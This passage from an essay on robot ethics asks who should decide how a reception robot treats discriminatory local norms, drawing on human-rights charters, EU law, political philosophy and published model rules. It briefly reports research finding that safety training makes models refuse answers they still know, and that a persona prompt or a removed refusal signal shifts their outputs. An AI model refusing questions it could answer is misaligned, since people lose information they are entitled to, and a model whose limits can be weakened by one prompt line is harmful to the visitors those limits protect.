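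One study compared five models' answers to multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey with those of people in 66 countries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave answers closest to those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations. The answers from BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages, and the Chinese model Qwen were the least WEIRD. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then classified each answer by whether it violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional documents. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models classified it as one.

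| Share of answers judged to violate rights | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| ASEAN Human Rights Declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Arab Charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| African Charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that BLOOM and Qwen were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Under the Universal Declaration, this is true only compared with GPT-4. Compared with GPT-3.5, which was at least as WEIRD overall, Qwen was worse by 0.1 percentage points and BLOOM by 1.7. Under all three regional documents, BLOOM violated rights less often than GPT-3.5, though by only 0.1 points under the African Charter. Llama-3, which was also fairly WEIRD, came last or second to last in every row.

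GPT-4 did best on every document in the table, but this could be a result of its safety training or general ability rather than its Western outlook. GPT-4, BLOOM and Qwen also helped judge the answers, including their own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 did not. If models judge their own answers leniently, this could have inflated GPT-4's results, as well as BLOOM's in the comparison with GPT-3.5.

The differences are also small compared with the likely errors. Two of the researchers classified 150 answers by hand under the Universal Declaration, consulting an expert where they disagreed, and the judges matched the final classification in 91% of cases. Most of the judges' errors were in hard cases, many of them about gender equality and discrimination, where a cultural difference would matter most. The spacing of the reported percentages suggests that each model gave about 350 answers, so the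 1.7-point gap between BLOOM and GPT-3.5 is about six answers.

Some of the violations don't express a value. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, but saying that elections are unfair isn't endorsing unfair elections. GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, so a model can be very WEIRD and still give sexist answers.

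The human answers give more reason to worry about pure deference. In New Zealand, 91% of people said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A robot that adapted to the majority view could be dangerous in some places. This is a reason to keep a limit on violence in every robot, but not to train robots on less varied data.

### When models accept limits on rights

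A developer's limits may also fail to carry over to other languages. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to help write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right protected by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They translated these into seven other languages, giving 1,152 in total, and asked eleven models for their opinion. Another model scored the written answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

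Most models accepted restrictions on rights more readily when prompted in Chinese or Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5's average acceptance score was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models also accepted restrictions more readily after natural disasters than during civil unrest, and accepted limits on economic and social rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political ones.

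Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers told each model to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average difference between these two conditions was 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B normally scored 2.27 but came close to 5 when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction.

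If robots behaved similarly, a Hindi-speaking visitor might get less protection than an English-speaking one from the same limit, and a building manager could weaken the limit by adding a sentence to the prompt. This injustice would differ from cultural export, because people outside the developer's country would get weaker protection than the developer's compatriots.

The study has several limitations. The translations came from Google Translate, and the researchers advise particular caution about Zulu. Four people answered 20 of the scenarios for comparison. Nine of the eleven models differed significantly from them in their written answers, mostly by accepting more restrictions, but the sample is very small. Every scenario concerns "people" in general, so the study doesn't test whether a model would accept a restriction aimed at a despised group. Several of the models are also now well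 out of date.

### Safety training and cultural knowledge

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the charge of cultural export. The researchers asked 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with 1.53 million human responses. Twenty-nine questions concerned topics that Western safety training often targets, such as domestic violence, gender equality and the acceptance of gay people. Models that had been through the full training process refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones.

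Zahraei and colleagues tested whether the models refused because they lacked the relevant information. When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers just before replying. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with a country's average survey answer, these hidden answers scored 0.718, while the answers models gave to sensitive questions when they didn't refuse scored 0.690. The pattern held for 19 of 23 safety-trained models. The researchers call it the "alignment veto" because the training seems to block information that the model still contains.

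The researchers then moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100% by strengthening or removing an internal signal associated with refusal. With the signal removed, the model gave the answer it had refused to give. This is good evidence that some refusals hide knowledge. But the difference in accuracy was less than a tenth of a point on a four-point survey question, and the average difference disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

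The veto explains only part of the problem. Of the 29 questions, 11 fitted the pattern of blocked knowledge, while on nine others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately. The problem is also not limited to Western companies' models. ALLaM, a Saudi model specialised in Arabic, had the largest gap between its refusal rates for sensitive and harmless questions, at 37.6 percentage points, while GPT-5 had almost no gap and was the most accurate on sensitive questions.

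Nearly every model was less accurate in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English. When asked in Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. A robot that relied on such a model might treat Iraqis and Sudanese as interchangeable, even if it spoke to them in Arabic.

Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should express local values that differ from Western ones. For robots, Olson's distinction between knowing a community's norm and adopting it is useful. Training that stops a reception robot from describing the occupants' norm makes it more ignorant without protecting anyone. A limit on what the robot does in the lobby can protect the women without removing its knowledge of the norm.

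None of these three studies put a model in charge of a robot. A model that rejects discrimination in a survey might still serve some visitors more slowly than others when controlling a robot.

### Tests written for particular countries

Developers could also make limits less parochial by testing them differently. Many multilingual safety tests are translations from English, so they carry over English-speaking developers' ideas of what is harmful. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) instead has 25 categories of harm specific to each country, based on its institutions, online platforms and laws. It tests sensitivity to local culture separately, using everyday requests.

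A similar test for robots would need both parts. A robot that greets people in the wrong order in Seoul has made a social mistake, and a developer who counted this as a safety failure would confuse etiquette with harm. But some local laws discriminate, so basing a test on them is also risky. If a country's law required separate service for an ethnic minority, the test could reward a robot for complying.

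### Telling a shared limit from a developer's taste

Three checks can help to tell whether a limit has support beyond the developer's own culture:

- Regional charters: do human-rights documents from the region contain it?
- Local critics: do people in the community, especially those who bear the norm's costs, appeal to it themselves?
- The developer's own society: does the developer apply it at home?

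The ban on refusing service passes all three. The African Charter, the Arab Charter and the ASEAN declaration all forbid discrimination on grounds such as race and religion. The African Charter also gives each individual a duty to respect other people without discrimination. The despised visitors would presumably object to being turned away, and the occupants waiting to meet them might too. Most developers live in countries whose laws already forbid businesses open to the public from turning people away because of their race.

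A ban on "address the man first" does less well. All three documents affirm the equality of men and women, though the Arab Charter qualifies this by reference to Islamic law, and none of them mentions greetings. Some women in the building oppose the norm. The check against the developer's own society is harder to pass, because a company that forbids "men first" in Riyadh should also forbid "ladies first" in Vienna. If it objects to only one of these, it is probably exporting its own culture's manners.

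A rule that bars a robot from greeting older visitors first looks like a matter of taste. The ASEAN declaration lists age among the grounds of discrimination, but few people would apply this to a greeting, and younger visitors seldom complain about it. The developer may well defer to age at home too, for example by giving up a bus seat to an elderly passenger.

These checks also work on the European robot that asks visitors to uncover their faces. Some Muslim feminists criticise the niqab, so the request might have a few local supporters. But receptionists evidently don't need to see a visitor's whole face, because they went on handing out badges in 2020 and 2021, when many of the same workplaces required visitors to cover their mouths and noses. Where security requires an identity check, a female colleague can do it in private.

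The Bangkok Declaration's call for an end to double standards supports the check on the developer's own society. Regional charters are useful because people outside the West negotiated them, but those people represented governments, which tend to leave out rights they don't want to grant. For example, none of the three regional documents mentions sexual orientation, although activists in Southeast Asia asked for the ASEAN declaration to include it.

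A designer might build a robot that won't turn away gay visitors, even in a country whose government objects to serving them. Local critics may support this limit at great personal risk, and the designer may apply it at home, but the charter doesn't explicitly include it. That omission doesn't show that the limit is merely the designer's taste, because some of the governments that wrote the charter prosecute the people the limit would protect. The designer can't defend the limit by appealing to regional agreement, and would have to argue that the visitors' complaint about being turned away is much stronger than anyone's complaint about seeing them served.

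## Who may declare a local norm illegitimate

A designer can be right that a norm is unjust and still not be the person who should decide what the occupants' robot does about it. Suppose an engineer at the supplier is appalled by the survey and remotely changes the robot's greeting in a building on another continent. The new greeting is fairer, but nobody in the building agreed to it, and the women it helps could not have undone the change if it had made things worse. Conversely, a building manager may have the right to choose the robot's greeting but use it to choose a sexist one.

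How much authority someone needs depends on what they want to do. A supplier needs hardly any authority to leave out a discriminatory function, but it needs at least a contract that allows it to reprogram a robot that someone else owns. Only a legislature can stop every competitor from selling the function.

Three tests help to compare the people and institutions that might decide. They should know the setting, or they will mistake courtesies for insults. They should be accountable to the people affected, who need a way to get mistakes corrected. And they should be independent of the norm, because people who benefit from a custom tend to judge it kindly. No candidate does well on all three:

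| Candidate | Knowledge of the setting | Accountability to those affected | Independence from the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law and courts | Moderate, since courts hear witnesses | Good for citizens, weaker for foreigners | Varies, since legislators and judges may share the norm |
| International bodies | Low | Mainly to states | High |
| The developer | Low, unless it asks | Mainly to customers and investors | High, but it has customs of its own |
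| The organisation that deploys the robot | High | To tenants and staff, hardly at all to visitors | Low, since it depends on the occupants |
| The people the norm burdens | High, especially about its effects | To themselves, but not to others | Mixed, since some grew up with the norm |
| Critics within the community | High | Low, since few of them hold elected office | Fairly high, but others may punish them |

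### National law and courts

National law has two advantages over the other candidates. Citizens can vote out the people who make it, and it binds every supplier, so a company that refuses to build a discriminatory robot doesn't lose the sale to a competitor.

European Union law covers much of the grave case. A 2000 directive forbids discrimination by race or ethnic origin in services available to the public, and counts an instruction to discriminate as discrimination. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian door-installation company had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters, because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court of Justice held that announcing such a policy was direct discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. A building manager who blames the occupants for the robot's behaviour is in much the same position as that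 director.

The court has also taken insults into account. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, but at an ordinary height elsewhere. The court considered this offensive and stigmatising, as well as inconvenient for people who wanted to read their meters.

But the protection has gaps. A 2004 directive covers sex discrimination in services, so a woman might be able to challenge "address the man first" if the reception desk serves the public. EU directives forbid discrimination by religion or sexual orientation at work, but not in services generally. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending them, but the member states stalled the proposal for years. Many countries have passed their own laws to fill the gap. Where they haven't, EU law protects a visitor whom the occupants mistreat because of ethnicity,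 but generally not one they mistreat because of religion.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation, though the prohibition doesn't mention sex. A robot that picked out the despised visitors by their faces would probably break this rule, but one that used the names on a guest list might not.

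The Act also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. They have to name the groups it is likely to affect, the risks of harm to them, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. This requirement was to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to December 2027. It mainly covers public bodies and private providers of public services, so it wouldn't apply to most private offices. A public hospital would have to assess its robot receptionist only if the robot counted as high-risk, for example because it sorted people by sensitive biometric traits. Even then, the hospital would write the assessment itself and wouldn't need the consent of the groups it named.

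### International bodies and Rawls's limit on outsiders

International committees can help someone whose national courts share the norm. In *R.K.B. v. Turkey* (2012), the UN committee on discrimination against women found that Turkish courts had let gender stereotypes influence how they handled a woman's dismissal from a hairdresser's. But such committees can only give their views to governments, and this decision came more than ten years after she lost the job. That process is too slow to help a visitor who needs a badge this afternoon.

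John Rawls discusses when outsiders may judge a society at all in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). In outline:

1. Liberal peoples should not demand that every society be liberal, just as a liberal state doesn't demand that all its citizens share one philosophy.
2. A society is "decent" if it doesn't attack others, respects a short list of human rights, consults all its members through representatives and has officials who sincerely believe that its law serves the common good.
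3. Liberal peoples should treat decent societies as equals, even though they are less just than liberal ones.
4. Societies that violate the human rights on the list lose this protection, and in grave cases outsiders may intervene by force.

Rawls imagines a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but lets other religions flourish and hears their complaints. He thinks outsiders should tolerate it. His list of human rights includes life, freedom from slavery and formal equality before the law, but not equal political rights, so a custom of greeting men first comes nowhere near justifying action by foreign governments. One building's refusal to serve a group probably does not justify such action either, unless the refusal is part of a wider persecution.

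Philosophers such as Kok-Chor Tan object that Rawls respects peoples at the expense of the dissenters inside them. But for robots, it matters more that Rawls is writing about governments' foreign policy. He thinks a liberal government shouldn't pay other peoples to become more liberal, but allows private citizens to raise money for that purpose. A robot company is more like a private citizen, at least while it has competitors. If one firm supplied the robots for every reception desk in Kazanistan, their settings would affect people there much as a law does, and Rawls's reasons for restraint would start to apply to the firm.

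### The developer

Developers of AI models already publish rules that decide some of these questions. A robot maker that builds on such a model inherits them.

Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the "final authority" on its vision for its model Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of homogenising the world's diversity, and lets operators (the businesses that build products on the model) adjust many of its defaults. Some protections hold whatever the operator wants. By default, Claude should not help an operator discriminate illegally against users on protected grounds, or follow instructions to demean users in ways they would not want. It should also tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere.

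The word "illegally" makes the despised visitor's case depend on national law, which doesn't cover it in the grave variant. The rule against demeaning users might still protect the visitor. At the very least, the robot would have to make clear that it wouldn't issue a badge. The same rule gives an odd result for the greeting, because whether "address the man first" demeans a woman in a way she would not want depends on the woman. Five of the 30 women in the building privately endorse the norm, and the robot can't tell which ones before it speaks.

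OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Only OpenAI can change the highest rules, while the business that deploys the model or the user can override others. In 2025 versions, the company promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", which seems to cover a fleet of robots that turned a group away. It also asked models to treat similar cases similarly, with attention to protected traits and local regulations. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as evolving and outlines a process for modifying individual rules. It also describes investment in public feedback through what the company calls collective alignment. In one such exercise in 2025, OpenAI compared the Spec with the opinions of more than 1,000 people, but the company chose which of their suggestions to adopt.

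In September 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on a draft code for its own MAI models. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code comes first, then the operator's policies, then the user's preferences. A model should fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. In the office, this order would put the building's management above the occupants and Microsoft above both. Microsoft does not yet use the draft in training but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code applies only to MAI models, not to others that Microsoft hosts, so two robots running on Microsoft's servers could follow different rules.

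In its *Trust Code*, Microsoft promises to follow the laws and customs of the countries where it operates, and also to respect human rights. The code covers the company's own conduct, not its models' behaviour. But a robot maker that made the same two promises would still have to choose between them whenever a custom was discriminatory.

Publishing their rules makes companies somewhat more accountable, because outsiders can compare a robot's behaviour with those rules. Hennis advises buyers to treat Microsoft's code as evidence of what the company intends, not as a control. But all three companies still make the final decisions about their own rules. Olson is uncertain whether programmers have the authority to write a robot's axioms, and the same doubt applies to these companies on a much larger scale.

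### The organisation that deploys the robot

Building managers know who uses the lobby, can change the robot's settings the same day, and are easy to hold responsible. Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services requires customers to keep human oversight of decisions that affect people's rights or life opportunities, and forbids uses that affect people in ways the law prohibits.

Building managers lack the independence to judge local norms because the occupants pay the rent, while the despised visitors pay nothing and may never come back. Managers sometimes have commercial reasons to resist prejudice, for instance if a tenant's best client belongs to the despised group, but a visitor's access to the building would then depend on being valuable to somebody.

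A manager is therefore the best person to decide matters of courtesy and put equal treatment into practice, but is poorly placed to judge whether the majority in the building is wronging someone.

### The people the norm burdens

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) holds that AI systems ultimately need to embody principles widely endorsed by the people they affect. On this view, the despised visitors have at least as strong a claim to be heard as the occupants, since they have more to lose from the robot's decision.

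The people affected by the norm know what it does to them, but they don't necessarily agree about it. The women in the building disagree about the greeting. The visitors haven't chosen anyone to represent them, and a self-appointed spokesperson might be as unrepresentative as the hardliners in Miller's prisons.

Burdened people can also be wrong about what justice requires. Men who are used to being greeted first may sincerely experience a joint greeting as a loss of respect. If feeling burdened were enough to make a norm illegitimate, these men could have the joint greeting declared illegitimate. So a complaint needs a further test, such as Scanlon's comparison of what each person stands to lose. The burdened have the best evidence for that comparison, but other people have to accept the comparison too.

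### Critics within the community

In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), Michael Walzer argues that the best critics are connected to the society they criticise. They appeal to principles its members already profess and show where those members fall short. Walzer compares the biblical prophets Jonah and Amos. Jonah goes to Nineveh, a foreign city, and announces only that God will destroy it for its wickedness. Amos speaks to his own people about their treatment of the poor, and can appeal to their shared history and law. When Amos judges other nations, he accuses them of atrocities in war, which anyone could recognise as wrong, and doesn't discuss their domestic customs.

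This suggests that different critics are suited to judging different norms. A foreign developer can judge the refusal of service with little local knowledge, as Jonah judged Nineveh. An insider like Amos, perhaps a woman in the building, would be better placed to judge the greeting. She could point out that her employer's own handbook promises equal respect.

Some communities may profess no principles a critic could use. Walzer thinks this is rare, because even rulers who govern in their own interest usually claim to serve everyone, and critics can hold them to that claim. He may be right about members, but a community can apply generous principles to them and none to outsiders, such as the despised visitors.

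The legal scholar Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im has addressed this gap. In *Human Rights in Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (1992), he argues that human rights will have little force where people regard them as foreign, so advocates should ground them in each culture's own sources:

1. Every major culture has some version of the principle that one should treat others as one would want them to treat oneself.
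2. Cultures have usually limited "others" to their own members, or to men.
3. Members can argue from their own texts and traditions for extending the principle to everyone.
4. Dialogue between cultures can support this debate, but outsiders shouldn't try to dictate its result.

An-Na'im had applied this method to Islam in *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990), following his teacher, the Sudanese reformer Mahmoud Mohamed Taha. Many jurists had held that Quranic verses revealed in Medina, including some that subordinate women and non-Muslims, superseded earlier, more egalitarian verses from Mecca. Taha argued that the Medina verses suited the seventh century and that modern Muslims should return to the message of Mecca.

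An-Na'im acknowledges that the method has limits. Discussing amputation as a punishment for theft, he concludes that Muslims can restrict it very narrowly but that human reasoning alone can't persuade believers to reject a punishment they think God has prescribed. Internal critics can also be punished severely for speaking. Sudan's government hanged Taha for apostasy in 1985. A developer that waits for critics within a community to declare a norm illegitimate may be asking them to take a risk that it could take more safely itself.

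Developers can also choose which critics to quote. Most communities contain someone who agrees with the company, so quoting that person doesn't show that the community authorised anything. An-Na'im's approach is more useful for changing a norm than for deciding what a robot should do while people are still arguing about it.

### Choosing principles when people disagree

If no single candidate has enough authority, a fair procedure might provide it. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that the task is to find principles that people with different values can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Reasonable people would still disagree about the true theory, and those who built it in would be imposing their values on everyone else.

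Gabriel would not simply leave this to each society. If a practice is oppressive or harmful to human life, he thinks designers may need to build constraints into a technology even where the practice has widespread local support. He discusses three ways to choose principles:

- Overlapping consensus, an idea from Rawls: people accept the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons.
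- The veil of ignorance, which Olson also recommends: people choose without knowing their own beliefs or place in society.
- Social choice: people combine their differing views by a fair rule, such as a vote.

Human rights are the most promising case of overlapping consensus. But Gabriel points out that rights which only forbid harm, though widely supported, give little guidance in many situations. Rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. In the lobby, nearly everyone might agree that a robot must not attack a visitor, but fewer people might agree that it must give the visitor a badge. People can also agree on the wording of a principle but disagree about what it means. A 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents found convergence on five principles, including justice and fairness, but also wide differences in how people interpreted them. Companies had written the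 largest share of the documents, and Africa and South and Central America were underrepresented.

The veil of ignorance gives clearer results. Someone who might turn out to be an occupant or a despised visitor would hardly choose a robot that turned the visitor away. A study by Google DeepMind (2023) offers some evidence from a simpler version of this situation. People played a tree-harvesting game in which some had a dense field and others a sparse one, and an AI assistant could help. In all five variations of the game, participants who didn't know which field they would get preferred the assistant to help the worse-off players. But not knowing one's field for a few minutes is much easier than imagining that one doesn't know one's sex or religion. An occupant who sincerely believes that the despised group is dangerous might also keep that belief behind the veil and choose exclusion as a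 safety measure.

Voting has the advantage that people have actually endorsed the result, which makes it legitimate in a way that a good argument alone does not. It also has a well-known defect. Suppose three equal groups of tenants are choosing who will set the robot's norms:

- Group A prefers the manager, then a panel, then a vote on every norm.
- Group B prefers a panel, then a vote, then the manager.
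- Group C prefers a vote, then the manager, then a panel.

Two-thirds of the tenants prefer the manager to a panel, two-thirds prefer a panel to a vote, and two-thirds prefer a vote to the manager, so whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. They also need a rule for deciding who votes and how to break the deadlock, and they could disagree about that in the same way. Gabriel recognises this risk of regress, and suggests using democratic discussion to compare proposals without expecting a perfect voting system. He also wants the process to allow for widespread moral error, since people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same.

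Daniel Bashir objects that Gabriel largely sets aside the questions of who controls the procedure and who would carry out its results. This gap is serious for a robot because, if the developer picks the participants, words the questions and implements the answers, the occupants may reasonably regard the result as the developer's decision.

### What the engineers' guidance recommends

In 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also sets technical standards, published some of the most detailed guidance on this question in *Ethically Aligned Design*. Bertram Malle co-chaired the committee responsible for its chapter on embedding values, and much of the chapter resembles his method of norm teaching. But the committee also held that universal human rights must constrain which norms are embedded, and that the norms should represent vulnerable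 groups as well as the dominant one.

One of the committee's examples is a racist user who wants a system to use derogatory language about certain groups. The system should resist because the community's norms override the individual's preferences. This reasoning works if the user is more racist than the community. In the grave variant of the reception case, the robot would face the opposite situation, in which one tolerant employee expects a guest and the community's norm is to turn the guest away.

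The committee addressed conflicts between the community and the designers separately. It expected local laws and norms to prevail often, but said that in some cases "the community may have to be persuaded" to accept a system that puts international law or humanitarian principles above racist or sexist practices. It also said that society may need new democratic processes to resolve such conflicts, but did not describe them. Persuasion respects the occupants, but the robot needs one setting to use until they are persuaded and another in case they never are.

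IEEE's committee recommended that a system or its designer consult users, designers and community representatives before adding or changing norms that the system learns after it starts work. Systems should document how they resolve conflicts between norms and make this available to the community and outside evaluators. A panel drawn from the community could decide on proposed changes.

Random selection would prevent the loudest occupants from dominating such a panel, but the majority could still dominate it. If 80 of the building's 100 occupants say "man first", a random panel of ten will have a majority for the norm about 97% of the time. It will have a majority of women only about 4% of the time, and will never include a visitor. The proposal therefore needs the outside evaluators, but the committee didn't say what should happen if they disagree with the panel.

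### When the law commands the wrong

In the cases discussed so far, the law has either protected the visitor or been silent, but sometimes the law requires discrimination. Louisiana's Separate Car Act of 1890, the law at issue in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, obliged railway staff to seat passengers by race. A conductor who put someone in the wrong carriage risked a $25 fine or up to 20 days in jail. A railway that used robots to assign seats would have needed them to seat passengers by race too.

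The ordinary order of authority fails in this case. National law is still subject to voters and courts, but Louisiana was about to exclude most black voters, and the Supreme Court upheld the segregation statute. IEEE's committee recommended building laws into a system only if they don't violate humanitarian or community moral principles. According to Hennis, by contrast, Microsoft's order of authority for its models doesn't change anyone's legal obligations. A developer can satisfy both positions by not supplying the function, since no law obliges a foreign company to sell segregation robots.

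Somebody has to judge when a law is too unjust to apply. The German jurist Gustav Radbruch proposed in 1946 that judges should generally apply even unjust statutes, because people need legal certainty, unless the injustice is intolerable or the legislators deliberately rejected equality. In 1968, Germany's Constitutional Court used this reasoning to hold that a Nazi decree stripping Jewish emigrants of their citizenship had been void from the start. The regime had been gone for more than 20 years by then, and the test is harder to use while the government that made the law can still punish people.

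Under the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should obey local law everywhere and, where it conflicts with human rights, look for ways to honour those rights as far as possible. For example, a supplier could challenge the law in court, read it as narrowly as its wording allows, or withdraw. The railway in Plessy's case secretly cooperated with the activists who arranged his arrest, partly because separate carriages were expensive. According to Microsoft's *Achieving our mission*, the company checks whether government demands for user data or content removal are valid, binding and consistent with the rule of law. These checks help against an official who exceeds their legal authority, but less against a discriminatory statute that a legislature has properly passed.

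A developer should not secretly program its robots to break an unjust local law. People who commit civil disobedience usually act openly and accept the penalty themselves, but if a developer in another country programmed its robots to ignore a segregation law, the local operator would be fined or jailed without having chosen to resist. The developer can still refuse to take part on its own behalf. If an operator knows the risk and wants to resist, the developer has no good reason to stop that person from switching the discriminatory function off.

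### Where the verdicts diverge in the lobby

None of the candidates is likely to object if the robot greets the older visitor first, so it hardly matters who has authority over that norm. For the other two norms, the likely verdicts are:

| Who decides | Address the man first | Refuse service to the despised group |
|---|---|---|
| A court in an EU country | Might find sex discrimination if the desk serves the public | Forbids it if the group is ethnic and the desk serves the public; otherwise depends on national law |
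| A UN committee | Would ask the state to discourage a custom that ranks the sexes | Would criticise a state that allowed racial exclusion from public places |
| The developer | Probably prefers a joint greeting | Probably forbids it |
| The building's management | Follows the occupants unless complaints become costly | Torn between the majority, the hosts and the lawyers |
| Those the norm burdens | Most of the women do not support it | Reject it |
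| Critics within the community | Reject it by appealing to the building's own principles | Reject it if they take up the outsiders' cause |

The candidates that don't depend on the occupants mostly agree about the refusal of service, and the remaining doubts concern their jurisdiction. For example, a court may have no power over a private lobby even if its judges deplore what happens there. This agreement makes it easier to defend a developer that acts alone, because the developer isn't substituting its private opinion for everyone else's.

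They disagree more about the greeting. A developer that imposes a joint greeting can cite the views of most of the women, while a manager who keeps the old one can cite the survey. Neither has clear authority to overrule the other, and the harm isn't too urgent for them to consult people first.

### Vetoes, appeals and published reasons

One way to combine the candidates' strengths is to give a veto to the people a norm burdens. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young proposed that oppressed groups should be able to block policies that affect them directly, as reproductive policy affects women. Even Rawls suggested that in a decent society, bodies representing people who have suffered oppression might draw most of their members from those people.

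The building could require a majority of each sex to approve the norm "address the man first". The men would approve it 66 to 4, but the women would reject it 16 to 14. If people answered anonymously about what they privately endorse, the women would reject it by a wider margin.

People have defended vetoes for bad purposes as well as good ones. John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina politician, argued in *A Disquisition on Government* (1851) that each major interest in a country should be able to block the majority. He wanted to protect the slaveholding South. In the office, the men could likewise call themselves a burdened group and veto the joint greeting.

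The building could prevent this by letting people veto only a rule that puts them behind others because of their group. The women could then block "address the man first", but the men couldn't block a greeting that treats everyone alike. Calhoun's slaveholders couldn't have used such a veto either, because they wanted to keep a distinction that put others behind them. Young visitors could still veto the custom of greeting older people first, and able-bodied visitors might object when the robot helps a wheelchair user before them. Requiring a majority of the burdened group to support a veto would deal with most frivolous objections, and the wheelchair user's need explains the priority.

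A veto does little for the despised visitors, because they don't belong to the building and nobody has a list of them. They need a right of appeal that works while they are standing in the lobby. A robot could connect anyone it doesn't admit to a person outside the building's management, and call the host in the meantime. The *Guiding Principles* recommend that complaint procedures be accessible, predictable and transparent, and that the people they serve help design them. The main objection is that appeals put the work on the person already wronged. Many visitors would go home instead, so a low number of appeals wouldn't show that the robot was treating people well.

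Whoever runs the building could also publish their reasons. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed this idea for health insurers deciding which treatments to pay for. Under their scheme, called accountability for reasonableness, decision-makers publish their reasons, rely only on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, hear appeals and submit to some form of enforcement. A notice in the lobby would have to explain why the robot addresses men first or turns some people away, and "the occupants prefer it" would not count as a relevant reason for treating a visitor worse.

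Publicity works best where people would be ashamed of the true reason. Occupants who openly despise the group might put up the notice with pride, and it would insult every member of the group who read it. Daniels and Sabin's requirement of relevance is meant to exclude such reasons, but somebody has to judge whether fair-minded people would accept a reason. If the occupants appoint that judge, the visitor is no better off, so someone outside the building should appoint at least one of the people who hear appeals.
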